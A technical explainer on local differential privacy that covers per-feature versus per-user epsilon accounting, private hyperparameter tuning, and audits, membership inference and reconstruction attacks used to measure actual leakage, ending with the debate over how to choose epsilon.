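1. Choose a record and find the largest box around it, equally wide in every feature, in which the classifier's answer stays the same. For a neural network, this means querying random points in the box and widening it until too many answers change. With a 2% tolerance and 95% confidence, each box size takes about 18,000 queries.
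2. Stretch each side of the box separately as far as the answer still holds, since a classifier may tolerate larger errors in some features than in others.
3. Use the randomiser's formula to compute, for each feature, the probability that the noisy value lands inside the box.
4. Multiply these probabilities.

The product is a lower bound, apart from the small tolerance in the first step, because the classifier may give the same answer at some points outside the box. Once the box is known, the formula gives the bound for every ε.

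Zheng and Hu apply this to a stroke classifier and the record of a 79-year-old with a body mass index (BMI) of 24. The device randomises only the age and the BMI. For the logistic regression model, the answer stays the same as long as the reported age, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is at least 0.63. The BMI can take any value. Their formula for the piecewise mechanism gives these probabilities:

| ε per feature | Total ε for age and BMI | Chance that the answer survives |
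|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37% |
| 1 | 2 | 59% |
| 2 | 4 | 77% |
| 4 | 8 | 91% |

For this patient, the half of the budget that goes to the BMI has no effect on the answer. Giving the whole budget of 2 to the age would raise the probability from 59% to 77%. But the device would have to choose that split without looking at the patient's record, and for other patients the BMI may matter.

In this case, the calculated bound almost matched the results of sampling 2,000 noisy versions of the record. The match was looser for a random forest because the region where its prediction stays the same consists of multiple boxes, and the method uses only one.

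The bound was looser still for a neural network that reads digits from images of 49 pixels. Even with the best randomiser, it started to rise appreciably only when ε exceeded 4 per pixel. This is largely because the bound multiplies 49 probabilities, so a 95% chance for each pixel becomes an 8% chance for the whole image.

The image tests also used a relaxed guarantee with δ = 0.1, under which the device sends the raw image one time in ten. This raises the bound from ρ to 0.1 + 0.9ρ but fully exposes about a tenth of the images.

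Zheng and Hu also argue that a lower MSE doesn't guarantee a better classifier. For example, an error that always shifts a value by 0.31 has an MSE of 0.096, while one that shifts it by 0.8 a fifth of the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged has an MSE of 0.128. A classifier that tolerates errors of up to 0.3 is sure to be right at least 80% of the time with the second error, but has no such assurance with the first.

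The bound concerns agreement with the classifier's answer on the raw record, which may itself be wrong. It also applies only to a classifier that is already trained and receives noisy inputs. It doesn't predict how well a model will learn from noisy records, because during training errors can average out over many users and the classifier's boundaries can shift in response to the noise.

The best randomiser for a single prediction may be a poor choice for estimating averages, and vice versa. Reports confined to the range from 0 to 1 are biased, because reports of a true value of 1 could average 1 only if the device always sent 1, with no randomisation. This bias may not matter for a single prediction, but it distorts averages unless the collector corrects for it.

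### Converting epsilon to a whole user

In Zheng and Hu's experiments, ε covers one feature or one pixel. Their range of 1 to 8 per pixel comes to between 49 and 392 per image. By sequential composition, if a device randomises k parts separately, each at ε, the user's total is at most k·ε. The parts can be features, pixels, photos or training rounds, and the counts multiply when several apply.

| Stated ε | What one user contributes | Number of parts | Worst-case ε for the user |
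|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per feature | One record with 10 features | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 per round | 100 rounds | 100 | 10 |
| 2 per photo | 300 photos | 300 | 600 |
| 8 per pixel | One photo of 1,024 pixels | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| 8 per pixel | 300 such photos | 307,200 | about 2.5 million |

This assumes that each part affects only its own report. If one pixel affects several reports, as in LDP-Slicing, the count is higher.

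A guarantee of ε = 8 for a photo also holds for every pixel in it, with the same ε. But a guarantee of ε = 1,024 for a 1,024-pixel photo doesn't imply ε = 1 for each pixel, because the device may have used the whole privacy budget on one pixel.

The sum of the ε values is a worst case, but the typical privacy loss can be of the same order. If two people differ in all of 1,000 yes/no answers, each sent at ε = 1, the loss (the exponent in the likelihood ratio) is at most 1,000 and averages about 460. If they differ in only 50 answers, it is at most 50. A part-level guarantee therefore hides small differences between people better than large ones.

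Finer accounting helps when the budget of each part is small. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant of the guarantee, uses a parameter ρ (rho) that also adds up over parts. A report at ε has ρ of at most ε²/2, and a total ρ converts back through

ε = ρ + 2·√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

For 1,024 pixels at ε = 0.1 each, ρ is 5.12 and the total ε is about 20 at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 102 from adding up the per-pixel values. At ε = 20 per pixel, the formula gives no saving over simple addition.

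Central methods that protect one record at a time also need a conversion. For k records, ε becomes k·ε, and δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). A guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per photo becomes ε = 10 and δ = 0.13 for ten photos.

### Local noise and DP-SGD on one axis

Cao and colleagues compare LDP-Slicing with DP-SGD at values of ε up to 12, but they plot LDP-Slicing's per-pixel budget and DP-SGD's per-photo budget on the same axis. When both are expressed per photo, DP-SGD's budgets stay at 12 or below, while LDP-Slicing's budgets of 1 and 12 per pixel become 1,024 and 12,288. The two curves then no longer overlap, so the experiment doesn't show which method is more accurate at equal protection for a photo.

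Relabelling the axis in pixels wouldn't make the comparison fair either. DP-SGD at ε = 12 protects each pixel at that level or better, but it adds enough noise to hide the whole photo. A central method designed to hide only single pixels could add less noise.

The two methods also differ in whom users must trust, and no conversion factor can account for that difference. A plot can still show both methods if it presents the gap between them as the accuracy lost because users don't trust the trainer.

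LDP-Slicing could also be compared with Mansbridge and colleagues' learned codes, since both methods are local. However, the learned codes relied on unprotected photos and a pretrained network, which LDP-Slicing doesn't need. A fair test would give both methods the same public data.

### Other conditions for a comparison at equal epsilon

The ratio of local to central error grows with the number of users, as in the yes/no survey, so a ratio measured at one scale doesn't apply at another.

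The definition of neighbouring inputs can change ε by a factor of two. LDP compares any two values a user might hold, while many central guarantees compare a dataset that includes a person's data with one that omits the data or sets them to zero. If each gradient has a length of at most C, removing one changes the sum by at most C, but replacing one can change it by 2C. A central ε of 1 under removal can therefore mean an ε of 2 under replacement.

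Methods being compared must also use the same δ. Near and Darais show that a single guarantee of ρ = 0.1 can be reported as ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. The same conversion gives ε = 2.25 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

Both methods also need repeated runs, because local noise adds to the usual variation from starting weights and data splits. If the standard deviation between runs is two points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a gap of less than about 2.5 points may be chance.

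Accuracy measured on a test set also has sampling error. In Mangala and colleagues' HIV data, a random forest reached 79.2% accuracy at a stated ε of 2, which is 3.5 points above always predicting "no failure". With 428 test patients, the standard error of that accuracy is about two points.

An average over runs can also be a result that no single run would produce, as the 55.1% for naive Bayes in the same experiment probably was. A hospital trains only once, so the spread or the individual results matter more to it than the mean.

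### NIST's guidance on stating a guarantee

NIST published the final version of its guidelines (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025. NIST says the revision made the draft's wording more precise. The recommendations below come from the draft.

Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy more important to real-world privacy, in many ways, than ε. Their recommended default is to protect everything a user contributes. To test a weaker unit, they write down two situations that an adversary might want to tell apart. For example, a shop sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, and one customer buys 610 of them. The adversary wants to know whether that customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. A guarantee for each purchase does not cover this case, because the two situations differ by far more than one purchase.

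The same test works for smart meters. Protecting single readings doesn't hide a household's pattern of electricity use, which could reveal equipment that uses a lot of power. Capping a user's contributions per day protects their activity on any one day but not their daily habits. Capping their total contributions is equivalent to protecting the user.

The draft calls ε values of up to 1 a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. It describes the protection from larger values as less clear, although many deployments use values up to 20. Anyone who converts from another variant should report the original parameters along with the converted ε and δ, so that others can redo the conversion.

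*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) includes a statement of this kind for models trained on users' devices. It gives the privacy unit, the definition of neighbouring datasets and the accounting method, and assumes a limit on how often each device takes part in training. The guarantee covers the intermediate models sent to devices as well as the final one. The statement also notes that ε doesn't account for hyperparameter tuning or for using evaluation results to choose the final model.

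### Tuning that is itself private

Hyperparameters are settings a designer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) points out that private training adds others, including the clipping limit and the amount of noise, and that designers typically repeat training many times to find the best combination. If they evaluate each run on private data, the chosen settings depend on that data and can reveal information about it.

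Under LDP, tuning that uses only reports the collector already holds does not increase ε, because it is post-processing. But some settings, such as the clipping range or the length of a code, change what the device sends. Testing those settings requires new reports, either from the same users, which increases their total ε, or from different users. If 20 settings are tested on separate groups of equal size, each group contains at most a twentieth of the users.

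A central trainer can limit the cost of tuning by stopping at random. After each run, the trainer stops with a fixed probability γ and releases the best run so far. If each run, including its score, satisfies ε-differential privacy, the whole search satisfies 3ε, however many runs it takes. Let q be the probability that one run produces a particular result, let a be the probability that one run scores no better than this result, and let b = a − q. The search then releases that result with probability

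γ·q / [(1 − (1−γ)·a) · (1 − (1−γ)·b)].

Replacing one record changes q and each of the two brackets by a factor of at most e^ε, so the total change is a factor of at most e^(3ε). Adding the budgets of 100 runs would instead give 100ε.

Tuning can also distort a comparison without leaking private information. If 20 settings are equally good and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the 20 will score about 3.7 points above the average. A new method tuned over 20 attempts will therefore often beat an equally good older method that gets only one. Both methods should get the same number of attempts, and final accuracy should be measured on data that wasn't used to choose the settings.

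### Reading an accuracy–epsilon curve

- Find out what one ε covers, and multiply it up to everything a user sends, including labels and repeated rounds.
- Check whether the test data are clean or noisy, and at which ε.
- Draw horizontal lines at the accuracy of a constant guess, of a model trained on public data alone and of the noise-free model.
- Follow the curve to the left. It should fall to the level of a model without the users' reports as ε approaches 0. If it stays flat above that level, as SPOF's might, the accuracy may come from information that the noise doesn't cover.
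- Follow it to the right. If it levels off below the noise-free line, clipping or compression is probably limiting the accuracy, and a larger ε won't help.
- For two curves on one plot, check that the trust model, δ, number of users and public data match.
- Look for the spread between runs and for how the designers chose the settings. If they tuned on raw data, the stated ε leaves out part of the privacy cost.

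## How actual leakage is measured and set against accuracy

The ε on an accuracy–epsilon curve is an upper limit on leakage, and a mechanism may leak far less for most users and against most adversaries. Two methods with the same ε can therefore leak very different amounts. Researchers measure actual leakage by attacking the system and counting how often the attack succeeds.

### Telling two inputs apart

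The simplest attack is the test described at the start, in which an adversary sees a report and guesses whether it came from x or x′. The adversary's advantage is the true positive rate (how often the adversary guesses x when x is right) minus the false positive rate (how often the adversary guesses x when the truth is x′). It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for an adversary who is always right. The earlier limits on the two error rates imply that

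advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The limit on the attacker's advantage is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1, 0.96 at ε = 4 and 0.999 at ε = 8. Randomised response on a single bit reaches this limit exactly, because the attacker's advantage is 2p−1, where p is the probability of reporting the true bit. The collector divides by the same number to correct the average. Bhowmick and colleagues note that under this test the guarantee is "almost vacuous" once ε is well above 1.

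When there are more than two possible values, the advantage can be much smaller than the limit. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, considers a user who reports one of 3,790 emojis by randomised response at ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The device sends the true emoji only 0.08% of the time. An adversary who has narrowed the choice to two emojis gains an advantage of 0.0005, while the limit at this ε is 0.5.

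Subset selection at the same ε sends a set of about 950 emojis that includes the user's true emoji half the time, and the same adversary's advantage rises to 0.25. The collector also needs roughly 300 times fewer users for the same accuracy, because the variance of an emoji's estimated share is about 3 per user, compared with about 950 for randomised response.

### What a large epsilon still prevents

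If an adversary could guess a user's record with probability κ before seeing the user's report, the chance afterwards is at most κ·e^ε. At ε = 8, a guess that had a one-in-a-million chance of being right now succeeds at most 0.3% of the time, but for a one-in-a-thousand guess the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

The number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of features d, so an adversary with little prior knowledge starts from a tiny κ. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* therefore proves that, under mild conditions on what the adversary already knows, differential privacy prevents reconstruction as long as ε grows more slowly than d. Bhowmick and colleagues give a similar result for a record that could point in any direction in d dimensions. The typical error of a private report is about as large as the record for ε up to about d.

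A large ε can stop a stranger from rebuilding a photo, but it may not stop a hospital employee from working out which of 1,000 known patients sent a report.

### What the adversary knows in each kind of attack

| Test | What the adversary has | What the adversary tries to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box membership inference | The finished model's predictions, the training settings and similar data | Whether a given record was in the training data |
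| White-box membership inference | Also the model's weights and gradients, and a known part of the training data | The same |
| Reconstruction by an informed adversary | The finished model, the training algorithm and every training record but one | The missing record |
| Audit of a local randomiser | The randomiser and two inputs chosen by the auditor | Which input produced each report, over many runs |

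Membership inference reveals only whether a record was in the training data, but that can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the data was treated for the same illness. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on. A black-box attacker can exploit this by training copies of the model, called shadow models, on similar data. The attacker knows which records each copy was trained on, so a second classifier can learn to distinguish those records from others using the copies' outputs.

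Reconstruction attacks are more ambitious because they try to recover a training record itself. If a logistic regression was trained without privacy noise, an adversary who knows every record but one can recover the missing one exactly by solving a system of equations. For neural networks, *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* trained a second network to turn a model's weights into the missing image, and it recovered recognisable photos from a small CIFAR-10 classifier. The attack worked much better when the adversary knew the model's starting weights, but it did not require knowing how training had sampled its batches.

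An adversary with an accurate reconstruction can also infer membership by picking whichever of two candidates is closer to it. But membership inference doesn't require an accurate reconstruction, and in the same experiments, values of ε far too large to stop membership inference were enough to defeat the reconstruction attack.

A reconstruction rate needs a baseline, just as a classifier's accuracy does. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) points out that the rate depends heavily on the data distribution and on what counts as a close enough match.

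An audit turns an attack into a number that can be compared with the stated ε. Since the true positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate, *UniAud* (2025) gives the rule

ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate).

An attack with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5% implies an ε of at least about 2.5, so a system that claims ε = 1 must have a flaw in its proof or its code. A low estimate is harder to interpret because the attack may be weak. *Beyond Membership* (2025) gives DP-SGD as an example. In 2019, researchers found a large gap between its measured leakage and the theoretical limit. By 2021, others had closed the gap by giving the adversary more power and choosing worst-case data.

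### Audits of local protocols

Most audits concern central differential privacy. In *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, Arcolezi and Gambs (2023) audited local protocols that a collector uses to estimate how common each of k values is. They fixed two values, randomised each a million times, and had an attacker guess the value behind every report. They then calculated ε from the attacker's true and false positive rates, using confidence intervals to get a lower bound that is valid 99% of the time. Even a perfect attack can't show an ε above 12.0 with a million trials, or above 7.4 with ten thousand.

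At a stated ε of 2, the measured ε was close to 2 for randomised response, at least half the stated ε for several other protocols, and about a quarter of it for binary hashing. The gap between stated and measured ε widened with the number of possible values, from a factor of up to 2.5 with 25 values to up to 5 with 200. Arcolezi and Gambs suggest that either the attacks are too weak or the theoretical limits are too pessimistic.

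For binary hashing, the attack is too weak. The device picks a random rule that sorts all k values into two groups, then reports the rule and, by randomised response, the group that contains its value. The attacker in the audit guesses a random member of the reported group. Even if the device adds no noise, the attacker guesses a given value about 2/k of the time when the device holds it and about 1/k of the time when the device holds a different value. The ratio of 2 gives a measured ε of 0.69. Arcolezi and Gambs measured values below 1 for hashing without noise and interpreted this as a potential privacy gain.

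An adversary who knows the two candidate values can check whether the rule puts them in different groups, as it does about half the time. When it does, the unrandomised report reveals the answer with certainty, so no finite ε holds. With noise, some reports are exactly e^ε times as likely under one value as under the other, so the stated ε is accurate. The same is true of subset selection, where the revealing reports are sets that contain one candidate but not the other. The measured leakage is for an adversary who has no idea which values are likely, so it doesn't show that a designer could safely add less noise.

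Arcolezi and Gambs also tested repeated collection with fresh noise each time. With at least 250 reports at ε = 0.75 or more, the measured ε for every pure-LDP protocol except randomised response reached 12.0, the most an audit of this size could detect. The stated total ε was at least 187. Randomised response leaked less when there were many possible values. With 100 values and ε = 1, a device sends the true value 2.7% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, so it takes many reports to identify the true value.

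The audit also found a bug in a Python package for local differential privacy. In the affected protocols, the device writes its value as a row of k bits with a single 1 and randomises each bit. The code first turned some zeros into ones at random, including the zero in the true value's place. It then set the bit for the true value to 1 with the intended probability but did not reset it to 0 otherwise, so that bit was 1 too often. For one of the two variants, these steps imply that a stated ε of 0.25 was really about 1.2, and a stated 1 was about 1.55. The package's developers fixed the error after the researchers reported it. Later audits cover more complex data, such as key–value pairs in *KV-Auditor* (2025).

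### Local and central noise under the same attack

Local and central ε describe different trust models, so one way to compare them is to train a model with each kind of noise and attack both. Bernau, Grassal and colleagues (2020) did this on five datasets in *Assessing Differentially Private Deep Learning with Membership Inference*. Their local version applied randomised response to every yes/no feature, or Laplace noise to every pixel, before training. Their central version added noise to the gradients.

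The models were small fully connected networks for hospital and shopping data, a graph neural network for researchers' collaboration networks, and a network pretrained on faces for photos. The fifth dataset was synthetic shopping data whose training records followed a different pattern from the test records.

They scored the attacks by the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold the attacker could choose. The AUC equals the probability that the attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The table shows the whole-record ε at which the white-box attack's AUC fell to about 0.5.

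| Dataset | Local ε | Central ε | Better trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays, up to 6,382 features | 6,382 | 0.3–0.9 | About equal |
| Shopping baskets, 600 features | 60 | 0.3–0.4 | About equal, local with 10 or 20 customer groups |
| Collaboration networks | 2,000 | 1.7 | Local, slightly |
| Face photos, 250 × 250 pixels | 6,250 | 1.5–2.1 | Central |
| Synthetic shopping baskets | – | – | Local |

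Central noise was not consistently better, although the local ε was often thousands of times larger than the central ε. The result for collaboration networks is weak evidence because the attack did barely better than guessing even without noise, and the local guarantee there protected only single connections.

To relate privacy to accuracy, Bernau and colleagues defined a measure φ. It is the share of the attack's edge over guessing that the noise removes, divided by the share of the model's edge over guessing that it removes:

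φ = [(AUC₀ − AUC_ε)/(AUC₀ − 0.5)] / [(ACC₀ − ACC_ε)/(ACC₀ − 1/C)].

Here ACC is test accuracy, C is the number of classes, and the subscript 0 marks the model without noise. Suppose noise lowers the AUC from 0.70 to 0.60 and the accuracy on ten classes from 80% to 52%. The attack loses half of its advantage over random guessing and the model loses 40% of its own, so φ is 1.25. Values above 1 mean that noise reduces the attack's advantage by a larger share than the model's. Bernau and colleagues found values above 1 on every dataset except the collaboration networks, but only within a small range of ε.

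A model can have a φ above 1 and still be poor. When the attack does no better than guessing, the numerator of φ is 1, so the model has lost a share 1/φ of its accuracy advantage over guessing. At that point, φ on the hospital data was about 1.5 for both central and local noise, a loss of about 67%. On the face photos, φ was about 1.5 for central noise and 1.1 for local noise, losses of about 67% and 91%. φ is also capped at 2, which it reaches whenever accuracy doesn't fall and the attack weakens at all, so a high φ doesn't imply strong protection.

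The comparison also leaves out the collector, the adversary that local privacy is meant to protect against. Both attacks use the finished model, whereas the collector sees every report. At a total ε of 6,382 on the hospital data, each feature has ε = 1 and is reported correctly 73% of the time. If two patients' records differ in 100 features, a collector who picks the record that matches more of the reported features will almost always identify the right patient. On the shopping data, where each feature has ε = 0.1, the same test is right about 69% of the time, though membership inference detected no leakage in either case.

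An average score such as the AUC can also hide a few badly exposed people. An attack that identifies 1% of the members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else has an AUC of 0.505, almost the same as the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Bernau and colleagues conclude that ε alone is unsuitable for comparing mechanisms and that developers should report attack results alongside it. Their results support using local noise to protect against outsiders who have only the model.

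### When the server itself attacks

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger adversary in *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*. In their setting, a dishonest server runs federated training and tampers with the model it sends out so it can learn whether a client's data includes a particular record. Clients randomise their data before computing updates.

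The distinguishing bound is an upper limit on what such a server can achieve, and Nguyen and colleagues add lower bounds. For one kind of model layer, the guaranteed advantage depends mainly on how likely the noise is to move a record so far that the server no longer recognises it. When the number of possible reports is very large, the advantage is about 1 minus that probability. A second lower bound covers attention layers, which vision transformers use. This bound is higher when the parts of an image have clearly distinct representations, which also help the model to classify them. Noise strong enough to blur those representations protects the client but makes the model less accurate.

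The experiments used four local randomisers:

- With image features from a ResNet, the attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was right nearly 100% of the time as ε approached 6. For one randomiser on CIFAR-10, pushing the success rate below 80% cost the model at least 20% of its accuracy.
- With vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the success rate approached 100% at ε = 3 and above, where the noise had already reduced accuracy significantly. The attack worked about equally well for different batch sizes.

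In further tests on four text datasets, the attack also worked against language models.

The vision transformer experiments show that noise can ruin a model's accuracy without hiding whether a client holds a particular record. At ε = 3, the distinguishing bound allows a success rate of at most 95% for the unit that ε protects. The experiments add noise to the representation of each image patch, and a 224 × 224 image has 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The worst-case ε for the whole image would therefore be 147, so the results don't show that an image-level guarantee of ε = 3 fails.

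This result differs from the earlier finding that membership inference fails at a local ε of 60 or even 6,382, mainly because the adversaries see different things. The finished model combines thousands of noisy records, while the server receives each client's update separately and can design the model to extract one fact from it. Attack results for one adversary therefore don't apply to a stronger one.

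### The dispute over choosing epsilon

Many researchers and practitioners consider the choice of ε an unsolved problem and a reason to hesitate over differential privacy. Judging privacy by how well two inputs can be told apart favours a small constant ε, as does NIST's draft advice that values up to 1 are conservative. But such values often destroy accuracy in models with many parameters. Bhowmick and colleagues therefore accept a large local ε against curious insiders. They add a layer of central privacy against powerful outsiders who see the final model, because they consider a small ε the only effective protection against them.

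Cyffers argues in the November 2025 paper that the real obstacle is estimating privacy risk, not setting ε. Privacy risk is hard to estimate by any method, on this view, and differential privacy only makes the difficulty visible. People's intuitions about this risk have been wrong before. In the 1990 US census, 87.1% of respondents had a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex, which many data holders would have considered anonymous. Any rival measure should also remain valid when someone processes the output further or combines several releases. Scores based on known attacks may fail as soon as someone finds a better attack, as the audit of binary hashing illustrates.

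Cyffers also warns that treating a small ε as a goal encourages researchers to change the accounting instead of the algorithm. In federated learning with Gaussian noise, the same messages from n participants can have a local guarantee of ε or a central one of roughly ε/√n. With 10,000 participants, a local ε of 8 becomes a central ε of about 0.08 with the same noise, because the central figure assumes that the server is trustworthy. Label privacy can also lower ε, because it leaves the features unprotected. If a model predicts a disease well from those features, they already reveal much of what label privacy was supposed to hide.

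According to Cyffers, Apple's first deployment advertised a privacy budget of ε = 1 but allowed 16 per day, so the total soon became too large to provide a meaningful guarantee. Cyffers concludes that the order of magnitude of ε and what it covers matter more than its exact value. But critics could equally cite this case as evidence that a single number is easy to misuse.

The two sides differ most over what to do when honest accounting gives a very large ε. Bernau and colleagues would accept it if attacks fail. Cyffers would first check whether the accounting is tight and then look for a better algorithm. If every algorithm needs a large ε, Cyffers takes this as a sign that private learning hasn't yet succeeded on the task, or that the task is to learn exactly what people want to hide. A developer could still add the noise, but shouldn't claim full privacy.

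Even so, Cyffers doesn't reject large values of ε outright, and defends them with the emoji example. In a yes/no survey at ε = ln 3, a device reports the true answer 75% of the time. For it to report the true one of 3,790 emojis as often, ε has to be about 9.3. To an adversary who considers all emojis equally likely, the odds that the report is true are 3 to 1, the same as in the survey. But if the adversary already knows that the user chose one of two emojis and the report names either of them, the odds are more than 11,000 to 1. Whether 9.3 is reasonable therefore depends on how much the adversary is likely to know already, which ε doesn't measure.
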